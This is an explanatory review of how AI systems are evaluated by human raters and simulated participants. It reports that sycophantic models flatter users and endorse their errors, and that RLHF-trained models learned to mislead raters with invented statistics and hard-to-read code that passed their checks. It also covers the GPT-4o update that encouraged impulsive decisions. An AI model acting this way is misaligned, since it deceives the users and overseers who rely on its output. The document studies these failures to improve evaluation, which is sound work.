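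Since people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9 points).

Some of these goodbyes may have been mere politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. However, participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. Moderately warm versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, and relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly on average. The goodbyes are therefore evidence that some people became attached, but only mixed evidence that warmth was the cause.

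Kirk and colleagues also gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing before and after the month. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. An interval this narrow is good evidence against a large average benefit or harm from relationship-seeking. The trial does not show whether a month with any chatbot is better or worse than a month without one, because every participant had a chatbot.

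### Is perceived alignment alignment?

Researchers have mostly written their own questions to measure whether users feel that a system shares their values, which makes results hard to compare across studies. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale.

The team began with 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier work, reworded them to suit any AI system, and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, leaving 274. Seven experts rated how relevant each one was, which cut the list to 106. The team then recruited 673 people, of whom 601 passed the checks and finished (the abstract gives 607).

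Each participant saw one of six scenarios and rated all 106 statements. The scenarios featured:

- a self-driving car
- a household robot
- a photo editor
- a travel-planning chatbot
- a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will
- a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas

The researchers next used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Two numerical rules suggested eight and six groups, but a plot of the results suggested two, and the researchers chose two. After a test on a separate sample, they kept 13 statements. Eight measure "value understanding", such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes", and five measure "value manifestation", whether the system's actions reflect what the user cares about. The overall score is the average of the two subscale averages, so each subscale counts equally.

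Answers within each subscale were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation). To test validity, Hegemann and colleagues showed some people either a careful or a risky left turn by a self-driving car, and others a travel plan for either the right London or London, Ontario. The scale detects failures that users can see, since manifestation scores differed between versions by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel plan. Understanding scores differed less, by 0.24 and 0.45.

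The division into two subscales may partly reflect how the statements are worded. All five manifestation statements describe something going wrong, such as "led me away from what I wanted", while the understanding statements are positive. People answer negative statements somewhat differently whatever the topic. The car and travel results suggest that wording isn't the whole explanation, since the bad versions lowered manifestation scores much more than understanding scores.

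A larger problem arises when users can't see the failure. A man whose health assistant persuades him to ignore his chest pain by reassuring him could rate it highly on both subscales that evening. If it had told him to call an ambulance, he might have complained that it led him away from what he wanted. Cheng and colleagues didn't use this scale, but their participants rated flattering answers higher, which is a reason to expect such mistakes.

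Hegemann and colleagues present the scale as a measure of perception, because users can't inspect a system's objectives. They suggest that developers might one day train systems on its scores, but warn that such a system may learn to appear understanding. For that use, they recommend adding behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

Perceived alignment is still worth measuring, since people who feel misunderstood may ignore good advice. It is also decent evidence of actual alignment when users know what they want and can see what they got, as with the trip to the wrong London. But people in the tests only watched or read about the systems, so they probably took "what I wanted" to mean the scenario's goal more often than their own.

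*TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) tried a measure that doesn't ask people for their opinions of the AI. In the study, 241 people and 200 language-model agents with assigned personality profiles separately placed items on a line, such as bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling". The closer the placements, the higher the score. People agreed more with the agent whose profile was nearest to theirs than with a random agent, but the difference was small (0.27 standard deviations). Flattery can't raise this score, but an assistant with a high score might still give its user terrible advice.

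### Can simulated participants stand in for people?

A month-long trial with 2,028 people is too expensive for a developer to repeat for every new version of a chatbot. Simulated participants are much cheaper, but Hullman and colleagues set strict conditions for relying on them. Several 2026 studies checked how closely simulated behaviour matches that of real people.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 published psychology and economics experiments with simulated participants. They used ten models and four agent designs. The first design gave the model no description of the participant, the second told it to act as a human participant, the third added demographic details, and the fourth gave it a full life story. Each combination of model and design produced 6,588 participants. The team scored 45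 hypotheses about human behaviour that later studies with people had supported.

They used two scores. The Probability Alignment Score measures whether people and simulated participants support the same conclusion. If π_h is the probability of an effect given the human data, and π_a is the probability given the simulated data, the score for a test is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

If an effect is 95 percent likely given the human data and 90 percent likely given the simulated data, the score is (0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.86. If the effect is only 10 percent likely given the simulated data, the score drops to 0.14. A directional version of the score treats positive, negative and absent effects as separate conclusions, so strong evidence for opposite effects also produces a low score.

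The Effect Consistency Score compares the sizes of human and simulated effects. It equals 1 − MSE/*V*, where MSE is the average squared difference between the two sets of effects and *V* is the MSE expected if the sets were unrelated. The score is 1 when the effects agree exactly and 0 when they match no better than unrelated numbers would.

Overall Probability Alignment Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. For comparison, simulated data that left every question completely open would score 0.5 on the simple version of the score and 0.33 on the directional version. Results on individual tests varied widely, with 25 percent scoring above 0.9 and 31 percent below 0.1. The best combination reached only 0.292 on effect sizes.

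When the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. For example, people tend to choose a safe option when a question describes gains and a gamble when it describes losses, but simulated participants often chose the safe option in both cases. Among simulated effects in the right direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

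Better descriptions of the participants didn't solve the problem. Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't reliably improve results, and demographic details raised the average score by 0.034. Life stories added almost nothing on average because gains on some hypotheses offset losses on others.

These experiments are well known, and the models' training data probably included accounts of many of them, which should have made the test easier. However, none of the ten models was among the strongest of late 2026. A stronger model might do better, but evidence from simulated customers suggests that capability alone isn't enough.

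### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench is a test of AI agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model normally plays the customer, and software checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. Two research teams replaced the simulated customer with people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first compared simulated customers with each other. The same agent succeeded on 67.0 percent of the shop's tasks when one model played the customer and 75.9 percent when another did. A reader could mistake that gap for a difference in agent quality.

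The team then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and measured the mismatch as

Σ *w*ᵢ |*s*ᵢ(human) − *s*ᵢ(simulated)|,

where *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate at level *i* and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. For participants in the United States the average mismatch was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, the human rate was 39.0 percent.

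Chance may explain part of the first gap. Seshadri and colleagues chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them in all five simulated runs, and it would probably have succeeded at a few of them on a sixth. The drop from 60 to 39 percent is harder to explain this way.

The mismatch was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with the first group, at 39.4 percent against 50.6 percent. A company that tested only with simulated customers would therefore have had a less accurate picture of how its agent performed for the group it was already serving less well.

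In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 models playing customers on all 165 tasks. Their index of human likeness averages six measures, covering how customers talk, how often the agent succeeds with them and how they rate the agent. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best model scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how well it imitated customers.

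Most general-purpose models, when playing customers, were easier for the agent to help than people were. The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of people and up to 77.8 percent of simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return.

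This habit would matter a great deal for a health assistant. Bean and colleagues identified incomplete information as one of the main causes of failure, and a simulated patient who lists every symptom in the first message would hide this problem.

The simulated customers rated the quality of the service too generously. The benchmark's automated pass-or-fail check also matched people's opinions poorly. People considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Either the check or the person can be wrong, since the check can reject a reasonable alternative solution and a human customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order.

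Zhou and colleagues tried to fix one model by telling it how real customers had behaved. Some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Their human baseline is also limited because the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, with no real order or flight at stake.

### Where simulation does work

Researchers can run the same test thousands of times with simulated participants, which is useful when the claim is about the AI agent's behaviour and not about people. If an agent issues a refund that company policy forbids, it has made an error whether the customer was a person or a simulation.

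A test of this kind needs simulated participants that follow instructions, for example about what to reveal and when. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well they do this and states that its score doesn't measure how human they seem. Following instructions may be enough for finding faults and repeating a test after each repair.

Simulation could also help researchers choose which experiments to run with people, even if its predictions are imperfect. Ashokkumar and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that skipping the experiment is risky, particularly when the size of an effect matters.

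To compare AI agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated participants for the full set of tasks and people for a smaller set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. They also recommend reporting whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated participants. The maker of the health assistant could use simulated patients to compare twenty versions, then recruit people to try the best three. If people made the best decisions with the version that came third in simulation, the maker should release that version.

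## What errors do human raters make?

Replacing simulated patients with real people removes the errors of simulation from a test but adds the raters' own. Some of these are random, as when a rater misreads a question or gets tired after forty answers. Random errors differ from person to person, so they tend to cancel out when researchers combine many ratings. But recruiting more raters doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for whichever answer sounds more confident.

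### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a panel of raters decides by majority vote whether a health assistant's answers are true, and each rater is right 75 percent of the time. In one case, raters make mistakes independently. In the other, a fifth of the answers are false but so well written that only 25 percent of raters notice, while raters judge the rest correctly 87.5 percent of the time. A single rater is equally accurate in both cases, since 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.75.

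| Raters per answer | Majority is right, independent mistakes | Majority is right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% |
| 25 | over 99% | 80% |

With the shared bias, a panel of 25 will almost certainly judge four fifths of the answers correctly and the other fifth incorrectly.

Human raters can make the same mistakes as each other. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 percent of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 90 percent of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from sentences that were hard to look up. Whatever the cause, people tended to be wrong about the same sentences,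 and a bigger panel would not have fixed that.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what a single quality score from a human rater captures. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5.

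Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual mistakes lowered it much less, probably because a refusal is obvious but checking a fact requires a search.

Hosking and colleagues then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, and hid these instructions from the raters. They also checked about 300 texts themselves, more carefully, to compare with the raters' judgments. The table shows how many texts the raters and the researchers each thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

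| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers, so anyone who used their ratings to choose the most accurate tone would have picked the least accurate one. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but readers have little reason to check a sentence that sounds confident.

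The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their own figures are rough, and the true differences between tones could be smaller. The gap between the two groups is harder to explain by chance, at least for the normal and assertive texts.

To reduce these errors, Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several people's ratings more carefully, but they tested neither. Their own checking shows that careful readers find many more mistakes, though they had designed the experiment and knew what to look for.

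### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when one quality of a text affects a rater's judgement of its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by sometimes showing raters an answer to a different question. For example, a correct guide to cleaning carpets is useless to someone who asked how to make sloe gin, but it is still correct.

The raters noticed the mismatch and scored these answers below the alternative more than 97 percent of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked the answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which changing the question can't cause. They had apparently decided the answers were bad and then found other faults to match.

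One possible remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria that raters score separately. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics with 51 practising lawyers, who judged legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version for each of 30 tasks, so they could compare the lawyers' judgements with the intended ranking.

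When the lawyers scored documents with rubrics, they rated the better version above the weaker one 54.2 percent of the time, barely more than chance. When they chose between two versions, they picked the better one 66.9 percent of the time. Choosing also took a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, against 4.7 minutes for scoring a document.

The rubrics seem to have done poorly because they didn't cover what made some versions better than others. On about three quarters of the criteria, the better and weaker documents got the same score. The halo effect probably wasn't the cause, because a strong halo would have pulled the rubric scores towards the same overall impressions that guided the lawyers' choices. Splitting a judgement into parts may limit the halo effect, but the parts have to include what matters. Rubrics also record why a document scored badly, which a simple choice between versions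 doesn't.

Giving raters a list of criteria can bias their overall scores. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, some raters checked for ten types of error and then gave an overall score. Their scores followed the listed errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Researchers can avoid this by having one group check for errors and another give overall scores, as the main part of that study did.

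Asking raters to explain their choices has similar limits. Hosking and colleagues used reasons people gave in an earlier study to decide which errors to look for, but they doubt that introspection fully reveals a rater's biases. For example, someone who trusted an answer because of its confident tone will probably say that it was accurate.

### Length and polish

Raters may be tempted to judge an answer's quality by its length, because long answers often contain more useful material than short ones and length is visible without reading. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

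Raters can miss even repetition when the language is polished. When the models used long words and technical terms, crowdworkers found repetition in 3.2 percent of the texts, while the researchers found it in 15.2 percent.

Yang and colleagues ran a stronger test of length. In their original pairs, the better document was longer 99.3 percent of the time, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended ranking almost perfectly. To separate length from quality, the team kept each excellent version and had the model write a new weaker version that was longer than the excellent one by the same amount that the old weaker version was shorter. For example, if the excellent version had 1,500 words and the old weaker one had 1,000, the new weaker one had about 2,000.

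Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the two documents in random order. They had originally chosen the excellent version 70.3 percent of the time, but chose it only 43.7 percent of the time against the longer document.

So experienced lawyers can prefer the worse of two documents when it is longer. Length may not be the only reason, because the extra pages may have contained useful analysis, and rewriting a document can change more than its length.

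The remedy here is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Let *L* be the advantage of being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. If being shorter hurts the excellent version as much as being longer helps it, then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 before the switch, and

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7 after it.

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so the lawyers would have chosen the excellent version about 57 percent of the time if the lengths had been equal. The corrected preference for better work is only just distinguishable from zero, since the 95 percent confidence interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

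A correction for length bias also has to make the right assumption about how the bias depends on length. In the original pairs, the lawyers' preference didn't clearly grow with the difference in word count. They may have responded to which document was longer but not to how much longer it was. If so, a formula that gives every extra word the same bonus would be wrong.

Length seems to influence raters much less in some datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected averaged 940. But most pairs were of similar length, which left raters little chance to show a preference based on length.

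Raters' preference for longer answers also varies between languages. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges that also collected human ratings, people favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, where they did so 85.6 percent of the time when judging relevance. Developers therefore can't safely apply a length correction estimated from English ratings to Hindi ones.

### Whichever answer comes first

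A rater who reads two answers may use the first as the standard for the second, or may have lost patience by the second. *PRIMEAPE* found that AI judges tend to favour the first answer. It is less clear how strongly order affects people who rate AI outputs, because researchers often guard against the effect without measuring it. Yang and colleagues, for example, randomised the order of the two documents, which kept position from favouring either one but didn't show how much difference position made.

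Swapping the order of the answers in half of the comparisons cancels out raters' bias toward the first answer. Suppose two health assistants are equally good, but raters pick the first answer 56 percent of the time. If assistant A always comes first, it wins 56 percent of the comparisons and looks better than B. If A comes first in half of them, it wins 56 percent of those and 44 percent of the rest, or 50 percent overall.

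Swapping the order of the answers turns raters' shared position bias into random error, which more ratings can average out. This works because position has nothing to do with an answer's content. Swapping does not remove the influence of an assistant's confident tone, because the tone stays with the answer in either position.

Swapping the order corrects the average but not each rating. If a developer collects one rating per pair and trains a model on those individual ratings, some will still be wrong because of the order.

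### Agreement with the rater

A sycophantic AI system seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behaviour in human ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen a favourite, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs.

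They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding the others constant. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped.

Having someone other than the user rate the replies might reduce the effect of flattery. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one correcting the mistake and one agreeing with it. Five crowdworkers, none of whom had stated the misconception, judged each pair.

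Raters usually preferred replies that corrected a misconception to sycophantic ones, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was deliberately hard. It used the most persuasive sycophantic replies from thousands of attempts, and raters couldn't look anything up. Even independent raters, who have no pride at stake, can be fooled if they don't know the answer.

Raters can favour flattering replies even when the problem isn't their own. Cheng and colleagues also had 804 people read about somebody else's dispute and one chatbot's reply to it. These readers favoured flattering replies about as much as the people who had discussed their own conflicts did. However, the instructions asked them to imagine being the person in the dispute, so they may have taken that person's side.

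The same conflict between accuracy and approval appears with a newer model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

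The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the default. But an AI judge rated the final emails about equally good with every version.

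The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the default. One explanation is that the default was already agreeable, since it sided with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants could tell supportive replies from excessive ones. They generally found supportive but balanced replies warmest, and in most conditions found the most flattering replies less warm. Moderate agreement may therefore be a bigger problem for evaluators than excessive praise, because raters are less likely to object to it.

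Warning people about sycophancy seems to correct their ratings more than their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed people's opinions of a chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt in a conflict or whether they intended to make amends. An evaluator who saw only the ratings might think the labels had solved the problem.

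### Raters' mistakes after training on approval

These biases become more serious when a developer trains a model on human approval, because training then rewards whatever raters fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often raters were wrong before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

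The team used two tasks for which it already knew the right answers. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model argue for one of them. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and source of approval | Raters wrong, before | Raters wrong, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
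|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests that imitated raters' checks | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

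Raters made more errors after the training even though the experiment included several of the usual safeguards. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements. They also tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of the raters in every comparison, so the increase wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

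The models had become better at passing the checks that people make. On the reading task, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests a rater typically tried. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of all the tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the rater's first test.

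Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their work was actually correct. When those models made mistakes, they misled people far less often. The flaws in the approval signal, rather than training itself, therefore probably caused the problem.

More time might have helped the raters, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people need around 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The official answers came from people who read with no time limit, so people can get these questions right given enough time.

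The study used small models from 2023 and covered two tasks. A current model would make fewer mistakes on both, but the remaining mistakes could still be harder for a person to find. Developers who check a sample of outputs before release can be deceived in the same way as paid raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, raters' approval misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

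In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A longer account followed on May 2. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three kinds of evidence that the company had before the release:

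- Offline tests, which ran the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- A trial with a small number of users also looked good. The company examined their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model.
- Expert testers, who had spent a lot of time talking to the model, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy.

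OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, despite the testers' unease. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of clicks. If the model had learned in training to please people at the expense of good advice, a trial that measured whether it pleased them was unlikely to reveal the problem.

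OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and emphasise long-term satisfaction more when using feedback. Neither account includes figures from the tests or the trial, so outsiders can't check how clear the warning signs were.

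The users and the testers judged different things. A man whose chatbot has just praised his plan to confront his boss may click thumbs-up, then regret the plan a few days later. His click records his quick approval while he is being flattered. The testers had more time, were not seeking advice about their own lives, and knew that OpenAI's written principles for its models' behavior discourage sycophancy.

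Expert raters don't always judge carefully. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of ten years' experience, but they typically spent under two minutes on each choice, and the length of the options influenced them. For a hard task, an expert also needs enough time and a way to check the work.

A tester's vague worry is a good reason to run another test, but it shouldn't always stop a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and we can't judge from one failure how reliable their instincts are. When testers said the tone was off, the company could have delayed the update for a few days and measured how often the model agreed with users who were wrong.

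## Whose judgement counts when raters disagree?

OpenAI's expert testers and trial users disagreed about the GPT-4o update, and the company followed the users' judgement. Raters disagree in most human evaluations, and how an evaluator should respond depends on the cause.

Suppose two raters read a health assistant's reply to a man with a headache. One marks it safe and the other marks it unsafe. There are three likely explanations:

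- One of them made a mistake. Perhaps she misread the dose, or was clicking through without reading.
- The instructions were unclear. One rater took "unsafe" to mean "could hurt this man", while the other took it to mean "could hurt somebody", such as a reader with liver disease.
- They differ in values or expertise. Both understood the question and read the reply carefully, but one thinks that a chatbot should never name a medicine and the other thinks that adults are entitled to the information.

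Collecting more ratings usually corrects for careless mistakes, and better instructions can clear up misunderstandings. Neither resolves a difference in values, so when raters disagree for that reason, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

Evaluators can't always tell which kind of disagreement they have. One test is to show raters the same reply again a few weeks later. Raters who meant their first judgement will usually repeat it, so a changed rating suggests a slip. Another test is to rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

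*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Fixing such faults in the instructions can reduce disagreement a lot. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters judged chatbots' replies to users with symptoms of psychosis and reached substantial agreement using criteria that the researchers had developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists.

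### How a majority vote can hide an objection

Suppose a woman tells the health assistant that she has felt low for weeks, and it advises her to talk to her family before she sees anyone else. The maker asks 100 raters whether this is good advice, and asks the same about a second reply that recommends a daily walk. Seventy of the raters belong to a community where people discuss depression openly, and 30 to one where it can bring shame on a household.

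| Reply | Larger group (70) approves | Smaller group (30) approves | Total | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to your family | 63 | 6 | 69 | Pass |
| Take a daily walk | 48 | 21 | 69 | Pass |

The totals are identical, but the disagreements differ. Both groups are divided over the walk in about the same way. Ninety percent of the larger group approve of the family advice, but only 20 percent of the smaller group do. Members of the smaller group may know something about the risks that the others don't.

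As with a shared bias, a bigger panel wouldn't change the result. The smaller group would lose every time on replies like this one.

Small panels can also underrepresent the smaller group or leave it out entirely. If the maker draws five raters at random from a large pool with the same 70:30 split, the chance that none of them comes from the smaller group is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. In 53 percent of such panels, the smaller group has at most one member, and a lone member's objection would look like an ordinary mistake.

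### Datasets that keep raters' identities

To find a pattern like this, researchers need to know who gave each rating. Many published datasets contain only the winning label.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. A companion set covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

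The team dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, though a rater who sincerely thinks all 350 conversations are unsafe would look the same as one who isn't reading.

Aroyo and colleagues found that agreement within groups varied, but the ranking of the groups depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement by a standard reliability statistic, while white raters most often chose their group's most popular answer. The groups were also small. With 22 Latino raters, the margin of error for a single conversation is about 21 percentage points, so the dataset is better for finding patterns across many conversations than for determining what a group thinks of one.

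*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then talked to 21 language models. They chose their own topics, some deliberately controversial, and scored the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's profile.

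Participants in the survey rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. They rated the importance of an AI system reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, so they disagreed even about whether value alignment matters. However, all participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

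Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, their judgements are hard to compare directly. If a nurse in Kenya scores one reply 40 and a student in Chile scores another 80, the difference could come from the raters or from the replies.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Of all the comparisons, 66 percent are in languages other than English, and 44 percent include the rater's explanation of their choice.

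Zhang and colleagues noticed that raters can't reveal a disagreement if all the replies they choose from are alike. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort, but she can't choose it if every reply is secular. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries using replies that expressed deliberately different values, and compared their choices with what 21 models wrote by default. The range of values in the models' English replies included only 41 percent of people's preferences. Four replies drawn from a model in the usual way included a traditional one just 15 percent of the time on average. Asking a model to write four replies at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60 percent.

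An AI judge classified the models' replies and matched the human labels on 80 to 91 percent of the labelled examples, so the 41 percent is approximate. But the gap is large, so high agreement among raters may only show that they had nothing to disagree about.

These datasets are hard to replace. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests language models fine-tuned for individual users, still builds on the PRISM data from late 2023 because few other datasets link detailed profiles to ratings.

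### When experts disagree

An obvious way to avoid these problems is to ask experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After spending 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

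The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. The value across all factors was 0.269, so about 73 percent of the variation came from the raters or from error.

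Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clarity about limits, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

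The interviews also revealed broader differences in approach, all of them respectable in psychiatry. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third, the strict rater, cared most about whether a reply would suit people from different cultures.

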